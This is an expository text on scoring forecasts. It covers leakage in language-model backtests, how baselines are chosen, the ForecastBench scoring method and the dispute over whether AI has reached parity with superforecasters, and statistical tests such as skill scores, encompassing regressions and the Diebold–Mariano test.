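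Dating errors can hide foresight or create a false appearance of it. If Ada warns on 1 May of a rise in interest rates that the bank announces on 3 May, but a database dates her warning to 5 May, she appears to have reacted to the announcement. If Ben writes about the rise on 5 May by editing a page still dated 1 May, he appears to have predicted it.

### Testing language models on the past

Researchers who want to know how well a language model forecasts cannot always wait for the outcomes, so many run a backtest. They choose a past date, try to limit the model to what was known then, and ask it about events that have happened since. This gives results quickly, but the model may have already seen some of the answers.

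Information about later events reaches a language model most directly through its training data. Developers state a cutoff date for that data, and researchers often assume that it contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested this assumption on a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it knew of no such meeting. When they first told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only questions about events after the model's release.

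A model that can search the web can also find information from after the forecast date. Search engines let users limit results to pages from before a certain date, but website owners change pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January–September of that year. One result was dated 14 January and highlighted the prize.

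Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A forecaster using a search engine in 2018 would probably have seen more about the rest of the city.

Filtering out pages that mention later events helps with the first problem, but it can also make a model look better in a backtest than it would have been. The original version of an updated page may have contained a confident prediction that turned out wrong. A forecaster at the time might have believed that prediction, but the model never sees it because the filter removed the page.

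The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021, somebody might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher tests a model on that question in 2025 and already knows the answer, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a model that knew when the questions had been settled. They recommend using a question only if the researcher could have confirmed the answer by the time of the test, whichever answer turned out to be right.

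Leaks on this scale would not make a poor forecaster look good, but they could easily change the ranking of two closely matched systems. If a model has a Brier score of 0.25 on ordinary questions, and leaks let it get the other 10% of questions exactly right, its average falls only to 0.225.

Writing the questions afterwards from news reports is riskier, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues subjectively judged that more than 90% of the dataset's questions were similarly over-specific. Even weak classifiers could get over 80% of its yes/no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions themselves.

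Guan and Chen built a backtest that tries to keep later information out. At the end of each month from April 2023 to March 2026, a small language model ranked seven investment styles, such as buying small companies or shares that had recently risen, by predicted performance. It received inflation and unemployment figures from a month earlier. The current month's inflation figure was not yet published, so the model received the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's estimate as it stood that day, taken from an archive. Past months used for comparison had to be at least a year old.

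Guan and Chen scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The median correlation was 0.154 with the Cleveland estimate and 0.009 without it. A simpler method, which averaged what had followed the four most similar months, had a median of 0.161. Much of the model's apparent ability therefore seems to have come from timely data and a search for similar months. The model had a higher mean than the simpler method, 0.131 compared with 0.070, but with only 36 months, the 95% confidence interval for the model's mean ran from −0.02 to 0.28, so it may have had no skill.

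Restricting a model's inputs does not remove what it learned in training. Guan and Chen used a model from 2024, so the first part of their test may overlap with its training data. The scores show no benefit from any overlap, with an average correlation of 0.111 in the first twelve months and 0.117 in the last twelve, which came after the model's release. But twelve months is a small sample for this comparison.

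The same dates limit what a forecaster can learn from her own mistakes. Ben's repair in the previous section added last month's error to this month's forecast, which works only if last month's outcome is already known. *When AI Advisors Agree* (Ramdowar, 2026) describes a case where most outcomes were not yet known. Ramdowar's company's AI platform issued four batches of price forecasts between April and July 2026, covering 232 shares, currencies and other assets about three months ahead. When the fourth batch went out, only one of the 696 outcomes from the first three had arrived. Nobody could have used a correction fitted to all four batches at the time, however well it might perform in hindsight. Ramdowar therefore presents his own statistical model of the errors as a retrospective analysis, not as a method the platform could have followed.

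### Forecasting something that may already have happened

A forecaster can also treat something that has already happened as still to come. This is a particular risk in forecasts about AI, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone tests it.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of language models helping to cause an epidemic. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

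The study presented these capabilities as hypothetical, but whether a particular model can match the virologists is a question about the present. Suppose an expert expects a model to match them in 2030, and a test then shows that one already on sale can. Her date is years out because she missed something that was already true, not because she failed to foresee a change. If she holds the median views, her estimate of the current risk is also too low by a factor of five, because she gives 0.3%, her estimate for when no model can match the virologists, instead of the 1.5% her own views now imply.

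To score the forecaster fairly, a scorer would record the model's release as the date the outcome occurred, the developer's first internal test as the date it was known privately, and the first public result as the date of publication. If the result was public when she answered, a baseline that reported it would have beaten her. If only the developer had seen it, her error is more forgivable, and an employee of the developer who answered correctly would deserve little credit for foresight.

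A later exercise by the same institute needs a similar check. In August 2025 the organisation Active Site told the institute about a randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. The results date from mid-2025, so some of the forecasts may have been about measurements that already existed. Those forecasts can still be a fair test of judgement if none of the forecasters had heard anything from the people running the trial.

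## Choosing the baseline

Ben's skill was zero against a baseline built from last month's figure and 81% against the long-run mean. Both results are correct, because each measures only how much he improved on its baseline. Before scoring a forecaster, a scorer has to decide which information should earn no credit.

### What beating each baseline shows

The simplest baseline is the long-run frequency of an event, or the long-run mean if the outcome is a number. A forecaster who beats it has used some information about the particular occasion, but possibly only the latest outcome. This baseline is therefore a poor test of foresight about interest rates. It works better for outcomes that hardly depend on one another, such as whether each of a thousand new restaurants in different cities survives its first year.

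Using a persistence forecast as the baseline exposes most copying. But Ben, who shrinks last month's value towards the mean, would still earn a skill score of 5% against it (an error of 0.19 compared with 0.20), so a small positive score does not show foresight.

For yes/no questions, the scorer has to turn persistence into a probability. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a swimming world record in a month. She holds it now, but a baseline of 100% would receive an infinite logarithmic penalty the first time a record fell. The scorer can instead use the share of comparable records that survived a month in the past. If that share is 98%, a forecaster who says 98% may only have looked up who holds the record.

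When a series climbs or falls steadily, the latest value is too easy a baseline to beat. Suppose a shop's sales rise by 2 a month on average, and the monthly rises vary unpredictably around that average with a variance of 1. Repeating the latest figure, known as the persistence forecast, gives a mean squared error of 2² + 1 = 5. Adding the average rise over the past twelve months cuts the error to about 1.08. A forecaster who does only this has a skill score of 78% against persistence but zero against a baseline with the same trend.

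A trend is a bad default baseline, though. Ben's index tends to drift back towards its mean, and adding last month's change to last month's value gives an error of 0.42, more than twice that of persistence. Ben would appear to have 55% skill against it.

The baseline Murphy examined in 1992, which combines persistence with the long-run mean, is a stricter test than either alone. A forecaster who beats it on a real series may have foresight, or may only have noticed a seasonal pattern that the baseline omits.

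A market price or crowd forecast is usually the hardest baseline to beat, since participants can use past outcomes, trends, news and one another's opinions. A forecaster can beat it consistently only if she knows or works out something it doesn't yet reflect. This is hard to show if her own trades or published forecasts have already moved it.

A forecaster that does worse than a market may still improve the market's forecast when the two are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model system that did worse than the consensus on a set of actively traded prediction markets. A combination of its forecasts and the consensus did better than the consensus alone.

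### Setting the rules in advance

The scorer should build any baseline only from information available when the forecast was issued. This applies to long-run frequencies as much as to late or revised figures. In Brier's rain example, the 20% chance of rain suggested by the long-run climate was available from the start, but nobody could know that it would rain on 30% of the occasions until the last one was over.

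She should also choose the baseline before seeing any outcomes. Take the British GDP forecasts in Castle and colleagues' overview as possible baselines. A hypothetical forecaster with a root-mean-square error of 1.3 percentage points over the same quarters would have a skill score of 38% against the model using past growth, 35% against repeating the last figure, and −76% against the model corrected for its last error. After the recession, an admirer and a critic could each have chosen a reasonable baseline that supported their view.

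Every updated forecast needs a new baseline, calculated by the same method. The scorer therefore writes down the formula, the data source, the number of past periods to use and how to handle missing figures, then recalculates the baseline as new data arrive.

Reporting several baselines together takes little extra work and shows where a good score comes from. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* makes such a comparison for sports. A statistical model that used home advantage and each team's win–loss record beat one that used home advantage alone by 0.8 percentage points. A prediction market beat the better model by another 0.4. A forecaster who matched the market would beat the crudest baseline by 1.2 points, but two-thirds of that lead would come from the win–loss records.

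### Skill that comes from pooling

Even a baseline that uses no later information can create false skill if the scorer pools outcomes that differ in how common they are. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in one town and 20% in another, and the scorer grades the same number of days in each. A forecaster who gives each town's average every day has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both. Across both towns it rains on half the days, so the pooled baseline is 50%, which scores 0.25. Her skill score is therefore 1 − 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36.

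Her skill score is 36%, even though she can't tell one day from another in either town. Her calibration is perfect, and she also seems to distinguish wet days from dry ones, because most of the wet days are in the town where she says 80%. If the scorer gives each town its own baseline, her skill score falls to zero.

Pooling also exaggerates real skill. A forecaster who removes 10% of the error within each town has a Brier score of 0.144, which looks like 42% skill against the pooled baseline. The exaggeration grows with the difference between the towns' frequencies. A forecaster who states only each town's frequency gets 4% skill when the frequencies are 60% and 40%, and 81% when they are 95% and 5%.

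The same thing can happen when a scorer pools periods. Suppose a monthly index varies around 0 for five years and around 10 for the next five, with a variance of 1 throughout. The mean over the decade is 5, so as a baseline it has a mean squared error of 5² + 1 = 26. A forecaster who misses the jump completely but forecasts the new level from the following month onwards has an error of about 1.8, which gives her a skill score of 93%.

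Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual methods of splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination (the ability to tell events from non-events) generally assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event. These methods do not carry over easily to a forecasting tournament with many topics and time horizons.

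A scorer can give each class of question its own baseline, but as the classes get narrower, they soon contain too few past cases to give a reliable frequency. She also has to judge what counts as common knowledge, which depends on who will use the forecasts. Residents already know which of two towns is wetter, but that information may be very useful to a visitor choosing between them.

### ForecastBench and the ten-day-old price

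A market price gives every question its own baseline, so the scorer does not have to sort questions into classes. ForecastBench, a continuing contest between language models and human forecasters, uses market prices this way. Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced the contest in *ForecastBench* (2024), and the Forecasting Research Institute runs it. The contest poses 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices or counts of protests. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

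The organisers compile each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and record that day's market prices. Entrants in the main competition (the tournament) see these prices. By the time they submit, the markets have had ten more days to react to news.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the two prices on 3,175 resolved market questions. The price shown to forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0843, and the newer one had 0.0767. These calculations come from a pseudonymous forum post, so they deserve more caution than the institute's own, but the post links to its code and its account of the scoring fits what the institute has published.

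The institute scores entrants against the newer price. Bastani and colleagues explain that it uses the market's Brier score as a measure of how difficult each question was. In Dominus's account, the calculation has four steps:

1. On each question, subtract the Brier score of the due-date price from the forecaster's Brier score.
2. Average these differences over all the questions the forecaster answered.
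3. Add the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.
4. Convert the result to the Brier Index.

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the index as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. (The institute first described the index as strictly proper. When a reader questioned this, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error, but explained that it does not affect the ranking.)

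A forecaster who submitted the due-date price on every question would have an average difference of zero in step 2 and an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3. If she instead submitted the price she was shown, her Brier score would be higher by 0.0843 − 0.0767 = 0.0076, and her index would be (1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.93. On a typical mix of questions, a forecaster who scores below 70.93 would have done better to submit the price she was shown.

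| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| System from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, unchanged | 72.3 |
| Shown price, unchanged | 70.9 |
| The institute's own test models, given the shown price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians. The institute's models did much better when they were given the price, but they still did worse than the price itself, so on the whole their changes to the price made it less accurate.

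Which price is the fairer baseline depends on what the forecaster could see. A model working only from its prompt could not reach 72.3 by copying, because it was not shown the due-date price. Dominus argues that this holds for every entrant, but tournament entries may use tools, and Bastani and colleagues note that models could improve on the shown price just by checking the current one. For an entry that can do so, the shown price is out of date as a baseline, and copying the newer price would earn a skill score of 1 − 0.0767 ÷ 0.0843 = 9%. The institute told Dominus that it chose the due-date price because tournament entries have such tools. That choice seems right for those entries, though a little harsh on a model without tools.

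Dominus then tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The post describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but this test uses the newer price. For the shown price, Dominus reports only that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored 70.93 or less, without a significance test.

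Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), beat the market. Luck alone would produce about two such results if every entry that wasn't clearly worse than the market were exactly as good as the market. Dominus thinks it is fair to judge these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out.

That argument is stronger for the superforecasters. The organisers recruited them for their records in earlier tournaments, before anyone knew how these questions would turn out. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was doing well on the leaderboard, so that choice depended partly on the same outcomes that Dominus tested.

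Dominus was right to leave out unresolved questions. ForecastBench (Karger et al.) scores forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast. Suppose the market price stays at 60%. Someone who copies it scores a perfect 0, while someone who says 90% scores 0.09. If the event then happens, the copier's score becomes 0.16 and the other forecaster's becomes 0.01.

The original rules also gave any model that skipped a market question the crowd's due-date forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find this too generous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage by collecting prices from the market websites. As a result, a model could have scored better by leaving a question blank than by copying the price in its prompt. Dominus reports that missing forecasts now count as 50%.

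### The parity dispute

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system had become the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. A test of whether the two were equally accurate overall gave p = 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests failed to detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute says the evidence favours parity over AI superiority, and warns that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

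Comparing the AI systems with the superforecasters is less reliable because they answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters took part in a single round in July 2024. According to Dominus, 57 of their market questions have resolved, and their median forecast on those had a Brier score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the due-date price, which is a skill score of 17% against the market. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions, while the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 on theirs. Concluding that Cassi's system is at least as good requires assuming that the market was equally hard to beat on both sets.

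Dominus checked part of this assumption. The average entrant does best relative to the market when the price is near 50%, and worst when it is near 0% or 100%. The gap between its best and worst results is 0.035, about twice the superforecasters' margin. Among the stronger entries, the gap is 0.013. Adjusting for the mix of prices in the human round changed the superforecasters' margin from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so the mix probably did not distort the comparison much. This adjustment cannot show whether traders were as good in 2024 as in 2026.

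The index can mislead anyone comparing scores from different dates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions in April 2026, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6. Their forecasts were two years old and their margin over the market had not changed, but the pool's average market Brier score, which the institute adds in step 3, had risen by 37%.

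Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied to the parity claim later in July. Its main objection, that AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from 2024, is correct, and the institute had listed it as a caveat. The company also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", but Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which, from about halfway through, participants could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss the questions. However, they stopped updating their forecasts before the questions resolved.

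Good Judgment then asks whether the top systems are copying the market, and cites a correlation of 0.994 with the prices shown. That figure is for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model that submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, so it isn't evidence about Cassi's system. An entry that copied either ForecastBench price would score 72.3 or lower on average, so if Cassi's 76.6 isn't luck, its system is doing something else. It could be showing foresight, or it could be using the price of the same event on a busier market, which might be more accurate than the price ForecastBench uses.

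As outside evidence, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* backtest on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI system performed as well as the market, but according to its written reasons for one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they put a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. If the market stood at 92%, their Brier score was 0.0064 better than the market's. Someone who rounded every market price above 90% up to 100% would have gained just as much, so this case is weak evidence of better judgement.

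The institute's comparison depends on forecasts from 2024 until results are available from the new superforecaster round it has announced for autumn 2026. Metaculus already runs contests in which professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited these contests as showing the professionals ahead "by a large margin", but the margin has since almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed the professionals by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

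### Default baselines

The table lists default baselines for scorers who have no particular reason to choose others. Each baseline uses only data available at the issue date.

| Type of outcome | Default baseline |
|---|---|
| Separate events of a familiar kind, such as rain or business failures | Past frequency for the same kind, place and season |
| A number that drifts back towards a stable mean | Mixture of the latest value and the long-run mean |
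| A number that wanders without a stable mean, such as an exchange rate | Latest daily value, not the last period's average |
| A number that grows or shrinks steadily | Latest value plus the average recent change |
| A number whose level occasionally jumps | Latest value, with the mixture reported beside it |
| A state that usually lasts, such as who holds a record | Current state, at the rate at which such states have survived in the past |
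| An event with an active prediction market | Market price at the issue date, with one of the simpler baselines reported beside it |

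## Measuring what the forecast adds to the baseline

Once the scorer has a baseline, she scores it on every question the same way she scores the forecaster. The score gain on a question is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's. Brier and logarithmic scores are penalties, so a positive gain means the forecaster did better.

Suppose the baseline gives an event a 20% chance and Ada gives it 50%. If the event happens, the baseline's Brier score is 0.64 and hers is 0.25, a gain of 0.39. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.04 and 0.25, and she loses 0.21. Ada thinks both outcomes are equally likely, so she expects to gain 0.09. With Brier scores, the gain a forecaster expects is always the squared difference between her belief and the baseline, here (0.5 − 0.2)². A forecaster who repeats the baseline gains zero on every question.

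### Differences and ratios

Subtracting the baseline's score gives Ada no reason to misreport. Her report can't change the baseline's penalty, so the report with the lowest expected penalty also has the highest expected gain over the baseline. Under a proper scoring rule, that report is what she believes. This argument fails if her forecast affects the baseline. For example, if the baseline is the average forecast of ten people including Ada, she may gain by misreporting to pull the average away from what she believes.

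Dividing by the baseline's score is riskier. If the scorer calculates a skill score for each question and averages the results, Ada can sometimes raise her expected score by misreporting her belief. With a baseline of 20%, the scorer divides Ada's penalty by 0.64 if the event happens and by 0.04 if it doesn't, so the same penalty counts sixteen times as much if the event doesn't happen. If Ada believes the probability is 50% and says so, her expected skill score is −2.32. If she says 6% instead, it rises to 0.26.

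Murphy showed in 1973 that skill scores encourage this kind of hedging whether they are calculated for single forecasts or for a whole collection, though the incentive is much weaker for collections. Suppose Ada believes 50% on each of ten unrelated questions, the baseline is 20% for each, and the scorer divides her total penalty by the baseline's total. Her best report is then about 45% on each question. With a hundred questions it is 49.6%, which fits Murphy's finding that the collective score is very nearly proper for a hundred forecasts or more.

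The skill score can stop being proper when its denominator depends on the outcomes. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, explain that the score stays proper if the scorer takes the base rate from other data and divides by the long-run Brier score she would expect from always forecasting that rate, which is a constant. If she instead uses the share of events in the sample she is grading, the score is no longer proper, except as the sample becomes very large.

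When forecasters answer the same questions, a skill score for the whole collection ranks them as their total penalties would, because the scorer divides every total by the same number. Averaging separate skill scores can change the ranking. If the event in the earlier example has a 50% chance of happening, a forecast of 6% gets a better average than one of 50%, even though 50% has the lower expected Brier score. A skill score for the whole collection is therefore a convenient way to describe a long record. The score gain is safer for paying forecasters or for averaging results over many short contests.

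Jolliffe and Stephenson also prove that a proper score that averages a separate mark for each forecast, as proper scores usually do, cannot treat all uninformed forecasts alike. If an event happens 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Neither can tell one occasion from another, yet the first scores 0.09 better. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest asking whether a forecaster beats the best uninformed forecast.

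### How much information a gain represents

In a made-up example, the baseline forecast is always 20%. Ada forecasts 50% on a quarter of the cases and 10% on the rest, and the event happens at those rates in the two groups.

| Ada's forecast | Cases | Events | Baseline's Brier score | Ada's Brier score | Gain in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 125 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.223 |
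| 10% | 750 | 75 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.037 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.083 |

Ada's Brier score is 0.03 better than the baseline's, a skill score of 19%. The logarithmic gain has a more direct meaning. On cases where she says p and the baseline says b, her average gain is

p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

This comes to 0.223 nats for the cases where she says 50% and 0.037 nats for the others, or 0.083 nats (about 0.12 bits) overall. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

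If Ada and the baseline are both calibrated, and she uses everything in the baseline as well as her own evidence, the gain equals the information about the outcome that her private evidence adds to the baseline. Her expected logarithmic penalty is then the uncertainty that remains given both the baseline and her evidence, while the baseline's expected penalty is the uncertainty that remains given the baseline alone. Information theorists call the difference conditional mutual information. Here the baseline leaves 0.500 nats of uncertainty, and Ada removes about a sixth of it.

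The equality fails if either set of probabilities is miscalibrated. Suppose an event happens in 30% of cases and the baseline always gives 20%. A forecaster who always gives 30% gains an average of 0.028 nats per case by correcting the baseline's overall rate, although she can't tell one case from another. Conversely, a forecaster with good evidence can gain less than it allows if she states miscalibrated probabilities.

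*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) separates these two abilities by splitting the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part. Refinement is the Brier score the forecaster would have had if, in hindsight, we replaced each of her forecasts with the actual frequency of the event on the occasions when she gave that forecast. In the paper's example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 75% before each wet day and 25% before each dry day has a Brier score of 0.0625, all of it from calibration, because her forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly but give the wrong probabilities. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated over the long run and has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from refinement.

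Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster's probabilities can be corrected without hindsight, by replacing each one with the frequency of the event on the earlier occasions when she gave the same probability. In the long run, this lowers her Brier score by at least her calibration score, whatever the outcomes are.

Good refinement is not evidence of anticipation, though. Ben sorts months by whether they follow a high or low interest rate, which is an excellent way to sort them when rates persist. The scorer needs to know whether a forecaster distinguishes between cases that the baseline treats as alike.

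### The regression test

In the earlier example, the index keeps nine-tenths of last month's value and receives a random shock with a variance of 0.19. Ben forecasts 0.9 times last month's value. If Ada does the same but also has evidence that lets her foresee a quarter of the shock's variance, her mean squared error is three-quarters of 0.19, or 0.1425.

| Baseline | Ben's skill score | Ada's skill score |
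|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean | 81% | 85.75% |
| 0.9 × last month's value | 0% | 25% |

When forecasts are scored against the long-run mean, Ada looks only slightly better than a copier. But her 25% improvement over the persistence baseline is all anticipation. That improvement is worth 0.14 nats a month if the shocks follow a bell curve and she states her uncertainty correctly.

Now suppose Ada has the same evidence about the shock but has never seen the index, so she forecasts only the part of the shock she foresees. Her mean squared error is 0.9525, about five times Ben's 0.19, and her score gain is heavily negative. A scorer who looked only at the gain would discard her forecasts, even though adding them to Ben's would reduce his error to 0.1425.

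To find information of this kind, the scorer fits a regression to past questions:

outcome = a + b × baseline + c × forecast + error

She chooses a, b and c to minimize the squared errors. If c is zero, the forecast adds nothing to a straight-line prediction from the baseline. If c is above zero and b is zero, the baseline adds nothing to the forecast. If Ada has never seen the index, b and c are both 1. If she starts from last month's value, b is 0 and c is 1, because her forecast already contains the baseline.

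A simpler version sets a to zero and makes b and c add up to 1, which leaves

outcome − baseline = c × (forecast − baseline) + error

Here c is the fraction of the distance from the baseline to the forecast that the scorer should move. At 0, she should ignore the forecast, and at 1, she should adopt it. With squared errors, the forecast outscores the baseline on average only if c is more than one-half. If c is between zero and one-half, the forecast scores worse than the baseline on average, but moving the baseline part of the way towards the forecast still improves it.

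Exaggeration often produces such a forecast. Suppose Ada sorts the thousand cases in the earlier table as before, but says 90% where she should say 50%, and 5% where she should say 10%. Her Brier score rises from 0.13 to 0.172, worse than the baseline's 0.16. Yet c is 0.46, and someone who moved 46% of the way from 20% to each of her forecasts would score 0.131, so her exaggerated forecasts still contain nearly all of her information.

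### Extrapolation and everything else

The regression goes back to Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969), which divides a forecast into two parts. The extrapolative part is what anyone could project from the series' own past. The autonomous part is the rest, such as what the forecaster draws from other series, surveys of investment plans or her own judgement. Their baseline was an extrapolation fitted to the data available before each forecast, and they measured how much of the outcome the forecast and the extrapolation each explained once the other was in the equation.

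Mincer and Zarnowitz studied forecasts of the American economy from 1953 to 1963, made by business economists, banks, large companies and financial magazines. One set of consumption forecasts had a mean squared error of 101 (in squared billions of dollars), nearly three times the extrapolation's 35. Most of that error arose because the forecasts were too low by about $9 billion on average. Correcting both for systematic errors of this kind reduced the forecasts' error to 12 and the extrapolation's to 31. The forecasts explained about 69% of the variation that the extrapolation had left unexplained.

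By contrast, the same group's forecasts of spending on plant and equipment added almost nothing to the extrapolation. They explained less than 1% of the variation that the extrapolation left unexplained, while the extrapolation explained about a third of the variation that the forecasts left unexplained. These figures rest on only ten or eleven years, and Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted their corrections to the same years, which makes the corrected forecasts look better than they are.

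How much forecasters seemed to rely on extrapolation also depended on whether Mincer and Zarnowitz scored levels or changes. In three groups' forecasts of the level of gross national product, extrapolation accounted for at least 98% of the predictive power. In the same groups' forecasts of yearly changes, the autonomous part accounted for between 86% and nearly 100%. The level of a growing economy is easy to extrapolate, which hides whatever else a forecaster knows. A scorer should therefore run the regression on changes when a series trends strongly.

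The autonomous part also lost predictive value faster than the extrapolative part as the forecasts looked further ahead. For quarterly forecasts of changes in industrial production, the corrected error was 49% of the extrapolation's one quarter ahead and 85% four quarters ahead. Mincer and Zarnowitz suggest that surveys, leading indicators and informed judgement are mostly useful over short periods, and that long-range forecasters should rely more on the trend.

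Economists later developed formal tests of whether one forecast makes another redundant, a property they call forecast encompassing. All of these tests can mislead when the baseline is flawed. If the scorer's baseline for the index is a month older than Ben's information, the regression estimates c as 1 for his copied forecast and b as 0 for the baseline, the same result as if he had foresight. Noise in the baseline can also push c above zero for a forecaster without foresight. When outcomes persist or forecast periods overlap, the usual formulas understate the uncertainty in the estimate of c.

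### Passing the calibration test

Many economists use a shorter regression, the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression, with the forecast as the only predictor. They test whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1, which should hold if outcomes match the forecasts on average at every forecast level. This tests calibration, and a forecaster with little information can pass it.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared daily forecasts of how variable the returns on a stock-index future would be from 2008 to 2022. A model that used prices from within each trading day had an average penalty of 1.78, compared with 2.52 for a standard model without them (lower is better). Yet the first model failed the calibration test (p = 0.001), while the second passed (p = 0.99). They split the scores and found that the first model was slightly miscalibrated but much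 better at telling volatile days from calm ones. They argue that bank regulators who rely on calibration tests may reject the more informative forecasts.

### Comparing average scores

A positive average gain may be luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. The scorer calculates the gain on each question or in each period, averages the gains and divides by the standard error of the average:

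test statistic = average gain ÷ standard error of the average gain

If the two forecasters are equally accurate in the long run, the statistic will lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time in a large sample. A good month often follows another, so the standard error has to allow for correlation between gains in neighbouring periods, or the scorer will count the same luck several times.

The test concerns accuracy alone. Ada and Ben, forecasting the interest rate over ten months, both averaged a Brier score of 0.09. Ada lost 0.08 to Ben in each of nine months and gained 0.72 in the month the rate rose, so her average gain is zero and so is the test statistic. But the average of their two forecasts would have scored 0.072, better than either of them. In the simpler regression, with Ben as the baseline, c is exactly one-half. The two are equally accurate because they make different mistakes,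 and Ada's forecasts contain something that Ben's lack. (With a single rise in the rate, no test could rule out luck.)

For the same reason, the regression can detect information sooner than a comparison of scores. On the index, the Ada who foresees a quarter of the shock's variance gains 0.0475 a month over Ben on average, but if the shocks follow a bell curve, her monthly gain has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Her expected gain would take 54 months to reach 1.96 standard errors, and even then she would have only about an even chance of passing the test. Her c would reach the same threshold in little more than a year. She needs only a c above zero to show that she has information, whereas beating Ben requires a c above one-half, because adopting her departures from his forecast has to improve the score.

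American inflation forecasts show a similar gap. Professional forecasters score better on average than consumers in the University of Michigan's survey, but Dimitriadis and Puke note that the differences are typically too small to distinguish from chance. When they tested calibration and discrimination separately, the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

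### Getting the direction right

Some forecasters only say whether a number will rise or fall, and many users only care about that. The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of directions they got right. The hit rate expected by chance depends on how often the number rises and how often the forecaster says "up", so it isn't always 50%. If prices rise in 80% of months and a forecaster says "up" in 80% of months at random, she will be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed a test in 1992 that compares the hit rate with this chance rate.

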